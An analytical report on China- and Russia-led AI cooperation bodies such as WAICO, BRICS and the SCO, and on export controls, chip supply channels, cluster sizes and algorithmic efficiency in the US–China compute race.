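The BRICS+ business forum on AI held its third meeting at Sberbank's Moscow conference in November 2026. Its main product is an online collection of about 80 examples of AI in use, from nearly 30 countries, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Sber Highlights the Role of International Cooperation in AI Development*. A Sberbank executive listed 12 requirements for technological sovereignty in AI, including computing infrastructure, energy and investment, but the forum is not known to provide any of these three. Its Russian–Indian trade demonstration used each country's own model, Russia's GigaChat and India's BharatGPT.

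Russia also promotes the AI Alliance Network, which Putin announced in December 2024. It connects national AI associations from BRICS and other countries, and aims to support joint research and help members sell AI products in each other's markets. It has no known computing facility or investment fund.

At the BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source community that would cooperate on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026). This could help members adapt Chinese models, though they can already download many of them without joining.

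BRICS has one institution that moves large sums, the New Development Bank in Shanghai. It has approved tens of billions of dollars in loans for roads, power and other infrastructure, and could in principle finance a data centre. But the bank borrows from Western investors, and it put new transactions in Russia on hold in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) is a political and security group of ten countries, including China, Russia, India and Kazakhstan. In September 2025, its leaders issued a declaration on AI that supported the UN's central role in governing AI and welcomed two UN resolutions on helping countries develop and use it (*Declaration of the Council of Heads of State*, 2025). The English text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists every member except India as a signatory.

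At the same summit, Xi promised SCO members 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in grants that year and 10 billion yuan in loans over three years, all for general development. The grants could have paid for about 8,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at the recent price, equivalent to 4,000 H100s. There is no sign that members spent any of the money on AI chips.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

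China's most ambitious project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point plan for governing and developing AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Pakistan among them. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries also joined.

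Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. By 19 August there were 38 signatories, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Signing the agreement is only the first step. Sputnik reported that the Russian government formally accepted it in November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. It is unclear how many other countries have done the same, or whether the agreement has entered into force. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported that WAICO was still working out its leadership and governance. No budget seems to be public.

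The agreement gives each member one vote in WAICO's council, according to Anna Sytnik, a member of Russia's BRICS expert council (2026, in *Интеллектуальное большинство*). If members can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority, which would require 26 votes if all 38 signatories joined and voted. The organisation may deal only with civilian uses of AI, so it could not openly run a military drone programme.

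Xi made several more concrete offers at the conference where WAICO was launched. According to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026), China would train 5,000 specialists over five years, set up AI application centres with BRICS, the SCO, the African Union and other regional groups, and provide an AI system for weather warnings. China could have made these offers without a new organisation. The training comes to 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of the 37 other signatories if only they took part.

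### What has anyone promised to provide?

| Resource | Most specific public promise | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | SCO grants and loans, not earmarked for AI | No known spending on AI compute |
| Chips and other hardware | None | None |
| Shared computing | AI application centres, with no stated capacity | No centre known to offer large amounts of compute |
| Standards | Russian–Chinese talks on harmonising them, and coordination through WAICO | No known joint AI standard |
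| Training | 5,000 places over five years | No published count of people trained |
| Declarations | Equal access, sovereignty and UN leadership | Several published statements |

The European Union's EuroHPC programme shows what an organisation needs in order to share compute. It has its own budget, helps pay for supercomputers and gives researchers time on them. It paid half the roughly €500 million cost of JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

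Russia already takes part in a much smaller arrangement of this kind. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation founded in 1956 and based near Moscow, lets scientists from its member countries use a supercomputer called Govorun, which includes Nvidia chips. But Russia pays most of the institute's costs, so the arrangement mainly gives partners access to Russian resources. Govorun is also far too small for frontier AI.

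China could offer useful amounts of compute without giving up much. One per cent of Huawei's expected 2026 output is 15,000 Ascend chips, with the computing power of about 8,800 H100s. That is more than six times the capacity of Russia's best-known pre-war machines. Divided equally among WAICO's 37 other signatories, it would give each country the equivalent of about 240 H100s. In theory, a country could use its share to repeat T-Bank's further training of Qwen in less than a day, but it could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

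### Equal access or a market for Chinese AI?

The members say they want to make access to AI fairer. Sputnik's *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026) lists equal access, technological sovereignty and transparent standards as aims, and contrasts them with control by a few Western governments and companies. Sputnik reported in July that Russia's foreign ministry said WAICO would put developing countries' interests first, so that every country could get advanced AI on equal terms. Tsinghua University's security institute says WAICO gives developing countries a stronger voice in governing AI (Tsinghua CISS, 2026).

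The concern about dependence is reasonable. In June 2026, an American licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all users. A government running a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines does not face that risk. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised China's open-source models as valuable for the world, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026).

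Beijing could still restrict foreign access to future models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights.

Critics think these bodies do more for China's influence than for members' access to technology. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová describes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as mostly a "container" for AI work that China already does with individual countries. She expects it to open markets for Chinese AI and build support for Beijing's positions at the UN. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is using parallel institutions to make state control of information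 seem normal.

China's own description of WAICO supports part of the commercial argument. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) presented it as a platform for "matching supply with demand". The Shanghai conference where Xi welcomed WAICO produced 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). That total is weak evidence of new export markets, because the purchases may not happen and many of the buyers were probably Chinese.

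Wider use of Chinese models may not earn their developers much money either. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also writes in CEIAS's collection, points out that companies can't charge high prices for models that anyone can download. Chinese companies could earn more from selling hardware and cloud services, but for now a shortage of chips limits what they can export.

Sytnik also asks whether WAICO will give the developing world more technological power or simply extend China's influence. Her position makes this harder to dismiss as a purely Western concern. The critics are right that WAICO has delivered little so far, but it was only months old in December 2026.

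Joining WAICO could also become riskier. Stanciuc reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camp. Members such as Malaysia and Kazakhstan depend on American licences for advanced chips, so they would have a lot to lose if Washington made them choose.

### Standards, payments and votes

Common standards could make it easier to use the chips and models that China and Russia already have. If developers agreed on software interfaces, they could move programs between Nvidia and Ascend chips with less rewriting. If regulators accepted each other's safety tests, a Russian hospital could buy Chinese medical software without repeating the tests. The details would take years to settle, and common standards would not increase the supply of chips.

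Countries that agree on standards can also promote them internationally. At the International Organization for Standardization, a draft standard generally needs support from two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. WAICO could help its members coordinate, but only those that take part in the relevant technical committee would affect the result. Those members would also need engineers who could spend years on drafting.

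Payment systems have changed more than AI standards have. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) lets banks send payment instructions and settle transactions in yuan rather than dollars. The number of directly connected institutions rose from 76 in February 2022 to 210 in June 2026, according to the USCC. By 2024, China and Russia were settling more than 90 per cent of their trade in yuan or roubles.

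A Russian buyer could pay for Chinese chips through a small regional bank that does little business in dollars. The United States could still sanction that bank, but the bank would have less to lose than one of China's large banks. Big Chinese companies remain cautious, and state-owned oil companies suspended purchases of Russian oil shipped by sea in October 2025. Occasional shortages of yuan in Russia also make payments harder.

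Trade between China and Russia exceeded $185 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to China Daily. Buying enough Huawei 950DT chips to match Freedom Holding's Nvidia cluster in Kazakhstan would cost about $444 million, or 0.24 per cent of that trade. Existing payment channels could therefore probably handle such an order, if Huawei would supply the chips and a bank would process the payment. But CIPS belongs to China, and BRICS has discussed linking its members' payment systems for years without creating a comparable system.

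WAICO's 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN General Assembly's 193 members and could form a useful voting bloc on AI, but China had broad support there before WAICO existed. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries develop AI skills and infrastructure, with more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly could also condemn American export controls, but its resolutions can't force Washington to license chips.

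The UN may start to fund AI in poorer countries more directly. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said the UN would soon propose a global AI development fund, according to Caixin Global. Such a fund could buy computing time for researchers in countries with few chips, though neither China nor Russia would be an obvious recipient.

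## Which channels matter most for frontier AI?

For China, the most valuable channel today is remote access to Nvidia chips abroad, because it offers the newest chips in the largest clusters. Washington can cut off much of this access, so Chinese-made chips matter more in the long run. Russia gets most of its new AI chips by buying Nvidia hardware through intermediaries, and its smaller developers avoid most of the training by building on Chinese open-weight models.

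The sizes for China are ChinaTalk's estimates from spring 2026, except the higher figure for smuggling, which is Epoch AI's.

| Country: channel | Size | Quality for frontier training | How soon it can grow | Can something else replace it? | Can a Western government close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: remote access | 1.03 million H100e | High: new chips in large clusters | Within months, with US licences | Slowly, by Chinese chips or H200s | Mostly, except small rentals and recommender systems |
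| China: Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million H100e | Medium: weaker chips and software | From 2027, as memory output rises | Only by Nvidia chips | Only by restricting memory and machines |
| China: smuggled chips | 0.45 to 0.66 million H100e | High per chip, but matching batches are small | Within months, until arrests stop a route | Mostly, by rentals or H200s | Partly |
| China: legal imports | 0.46 million H100e | Low for the H20, high for the H200 | Within months, if both governments agree | Partly, by smuggling and rentals | Yes |
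| China: engineers from Western suppliers | Unknown | Indirect, through better chip factories | Over years | No | Partly |
| China: Russian materials and energy | Small | None directly | Over years | Yes, except perhaps helium | No |
| Russia: Nvidia chips through intermediaries | Unknown, perhaps up to 13,000 H100e from one exporter in 2024 | High, if one developer can gather enough | Within months | Only by Chinese chips | Partly |
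| Russia: Chinese AI chips | Test quantities | Medium | When Huawei has chips to spare | Yes, by Nvidia chips | No, but sanctions deter banks |
| Russia: chips rented abroad | None known | High, but in very small clusters | From 2027 | Yes, by imported chips | Mostly |
| Russia: Chinese open-weight models | 35% of tokens on Yandex's AI platform | A good starting point for further training | With each release | Partly, by Western and Russian models | No |

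### What would China lose without each channel?

Removing each source in turn from ChinaTalk's estimate gives a rough measure of how much that source matters. The last two columns repeat the test with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000.

| Source removed | Left of 2.84 million H100e | Loss | Left of 3.05 million H100e | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.82 million | 36% | 2.02 million | 34% |
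| Chinese-made chips | 1.94 million | 32% | 2.15 million | 30% |
| Smuggled chips | 2.39 million | 16% | 2.39 million | 22% |
| Legal imports | 2.38 million | 16% | 2.59 million | 15% |

The ranking in the table depends on uncertain estimates. If smuggled chips totalled 1.6 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggling would be the largest source, with 40 per cent of the total. If Chinese companies rent only the 670,000 H100e in King's lower estimate, remote access falls to 27 per cent, behind Chinese-made chips at 36 per cent.

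The test also treats the four sources as if Washington could remove them in the same way. A Chinese company loses rented chips when its contract ends or the operator stops serving it. For the other three sources, controls can only reduce future supply, because Washington can't take back chips that are already in China.

Legal imports are the smallest or second-smallest source in the test, but they could grow the most. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire considers a year in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s. Those sales would more than double ChinaTalk's total and equal about 3.4 times Huawei's expected output for 2026. (McGuire, who supports the controls, is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, or CFR, an American think tank.) IFP points out that the BIS rule gives no method for checking whether such sales would reduce supply to American customers, which leaves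 BIS a lot of freedom to decide how many to allow.

Smuggled chips probably matter more for training than their share of the total implies, because smugglers prefer the most powerful chips. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent (range 1 to 40 per cent) of the training compute China acquired in 2024, compared with 6 per cent of its inference compute.

### How Chinese are the Chinese-made chips?

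Many chips in the "Chinese-made" row contain foreign parts. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two. Those chips would have needed about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could have supplied all of the dies even if Huawei wasted a third of what TSMC made.

McGuire thinks it is possible that few or none of these dies came from SMIC. A comment in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* describes all of the 910C's dies and high-bandwidth memory as imported. If that is right and also true of the 910B, about 93 per cent of the compute in ChinaTalk's total depends on foreign dies or memory. The rest is about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese companies, some of which have also used foreign fabs.

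Future chips should depend less on TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC could make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. The report's baseline forecast for Ascend production needed at most 20,000 of them. Memory still limits production more than SMIC's capacity does.

### How large a cluster can China use?

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e covers all Chinese companies and laboratories together, and a developer can't train one model on all of it. Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China, has only about 3 per cent of that total. Anthropic had around 500,000 H100e at a single Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e across all its sites, or 60 per cent of the estimated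 Chinese total.

Remote access therefore matters more than its 36 per cent share suggests. The cluster that ByteDance and Oracle planned in Southeast Asia would have more than 600,000 H100e, over seven times Horinger's capacity. If the November rule stops such projects, China will lose its best chance of getting a cluster that size soon.

H200 sales could provide another. McGuire calculates that 3 million chips divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would give each company 750,000. In late 2025, that would have been nearly three times the size of the largest data centre in operation. The largest is now much bigger, so 750,000 H200s would be about two-thirds of its size, but still about nine times the size of Horinger.

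Clusters of Chinese chips may also be less useful for training than their size suggests. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, while ChinaTalk's conversion rate puts it at 77 per cent. Cunningham reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei said its chips had supported the training of DeepSeek's V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, but did not say at which stage. Fine-tuning a model on Huawei's Ascend chips would be much easier than training it on them from scratch, so V4 doesn't settle how useful the chips are for training.

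### Do the controls work or backfire?

McGuire argues that the controls work because Huawei can't make up for weak chips by producing more of them. In late 2025 he forecast that Huawei would make 1 million AI chips in 2026, or 2 million on deliberately generous assumptions. Even 2 million would give it at most about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, with just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, which is close to McGuire's forecast.

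His forecast covers only production, so it leaves out the million or so H100e that Chinese companies could rent. It is good evidence that the controls have held back Chinese chipmaking, but weaker evidence of how much compute Chinese developers could use before November 2026.

*Ball game's over* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that the controls have cost American companies the Chinese market. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but none had bought any by mid-May. Tom's Hardware reported that, a day after BIS published the rule allowing the sales, Chinese customs officers received orders to block the chips.

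McGuire had interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal to allow H20 imports as a bargaining tactic. Brookings thinks Beijing is accepting weaker AI models now to build a stronger chip industry. It compares this with how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payment card market for years while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment there only in 2024.

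China's four-month refusal of a much better chip fits the Brookings explanation well, although a government holding out for Blackwells might also refuse it. The comparison with payment cards is weaker because UnionPay could buy the computers it needed to build a card network, while SMIC can't buy EUV machines and CXMT is still learning to make high-bandwidth memory.

Brookings also calls the reported scale of remote access marginal, which is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's estimate that remote access provides more compute than all Chinese-made chips. Brookings says a shortage of compute has left Chinese models months behind American ones, so it agrees with McGuire that the controls have an effect now. They disagree mainly about whether Chinese chips will catch up.

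Mishel Kondi of C4ADS points out that China's drive for self-reliance came before the chip controls, with the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015. She thinks it is too early to call the controls a success or a failure, but says they have created "real challenges" for China's compute. She also warns that giving China more advanced chips could speed up its efforts to make its own. The Trump administration had hoped that access to H200s would instead keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

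The 2015 plan explains why China wants its own chips, but the controls may still have affected how quickly it developed them. In 2024, Chinese buyers legally received about 1 million Nvidia chips, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, according to Epoch AI. Many of those buyers would probably have stayed with Nvidia if they could. The controls brought Huawei customers but denied it memory and chipmaking machines. In 2026 Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so extra customers help it less than the memory shortage hurts it. That could change once CXMT produces memory in large quantities.

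Brookings warned in June that extending controls to third countries would isolate American companies. Washington extended them in November, and Malaysia told its data centres to comply. The warning may prove right later, but for now Huawei can't supply enough chips to give such countries a real alternative.

In Russia, where chipmaking is decades behind, sanctions mainly give companies a reason to buy from China.

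### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Export controls restrict compute, but developers can also improve models by using more efficient algorithms (Barnett, 2025). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train.

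The usual estimate of 10^26 calculations for a frontier run is therefore too high for several leading models, though probably not for the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks Anthropic's biggest models used more than 10^26. But he cut his guess for the company's Opus 4 series from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. 25,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would complete 10^26 calculations in about four months.

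Chinese companies have enough chips for that. In theory, Horinger could do it in about five weeks. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

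A company with 25,000 H100s could not necessarily match Anthropic's results. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A Chinese developer without the same methods would need more compute for the same result.

Those methods improve quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. A run of 10^26 calculations would take INF Tech's Indonesian cluster about 17 months. At that rate of improvement, the cluster could reach the same capability in under three months with methods from a year later.

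At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute would match the leader's current model after about 15 months:

delay in years = ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.3

This assumes that the follower's compute stays the same and that it learns every new method immediately. Meanwhile, the leader would have used the same methods to build something better. Better algorithms greatly reduce the compute needed to match earlier frontier models, but they don't by themselves reduce the leader's advantage at the current frontier.

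They may even increase it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements work better in larger training runs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A real example is the transformer, whose advantage over older language models grew with compute, according to research summarised in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

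Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A developer with a tenth of the leader's research compute and the same amount of labour would progress at about 35 per cent of the leader's rate. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as much labour. China's lead over the United States in sampled NeurIPS authors, 41 per cent to 34, is far short of that. AI models now do some of the research, and they need chips too. The exponents are only assumptions, but the model shows why a large research workforce can't easily make up for a shortage of compute.

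At $2 per chip-hour, the training run DeepSeek disclosed for V3 cost about $5.6 million. Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that this figure covered only the final run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. He saw some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed export controls had failed to restrain China, but he rejected the conclusion some people drew from the low reported costs, that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips.

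Reinforcement learning could make China's mixed collection of chips more useful. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. The gain came mainly from later training, where much of the compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is a kind of inference. A developer can spread this work across several sites more easily than the initial training and use chips with fast memory, such as the H20, but still needs a lot of them.

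### How much compute is enough?

Many uses of AI don't need a frontier model. Brookings argues that China's policy is to spread useful AI through the economy, and that being a few months behind matters little for most business tasks. By one estimate it cites, Chinese models cost about a sixth as much per token as leading American ones.

Military uses can need even less compute. ChinaTalk estimated the demand from all of China's surveillance, military and industrial systems at only 45,000 H100e. Chinese-made chips provide about 20 times that. Even if the estimate is several times too low, China could run these systems without remote access, smuggling or legal imports. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings cites, also thinks the Chinese military can manage with domestic chips. Institutions linked to the military still try to buy Nvidia chips, but possibly only because they prefer Nvidia's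 software.

The argument that a "good enough" model will do is weaker where two sides compete directly. If one side's model finds a software flaw first, that side can exploit it before the other repairs it. The argument is also weaker in AI research, because a better model can help its developer build the next one sooner.

Spreading AI through the economy also takes chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese businesses would need about 136,000 more installed H100 equivalents to use AI as much as American businesses do. China has that many, but businesses that give long tasks to AI agents will need far more.

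Russia can do a lot with the chips it already gets. A few dozen are enough to adapt a Chinese model to the Russian language or train a system that recognises vehicles in drone video. A few thousand could run a popular chatbot. Western governments can't realistically keep such small numbers out of Russia, though they can make it difficult for Sberbank to gather the tens of thousands it would need to compete at the frontier.
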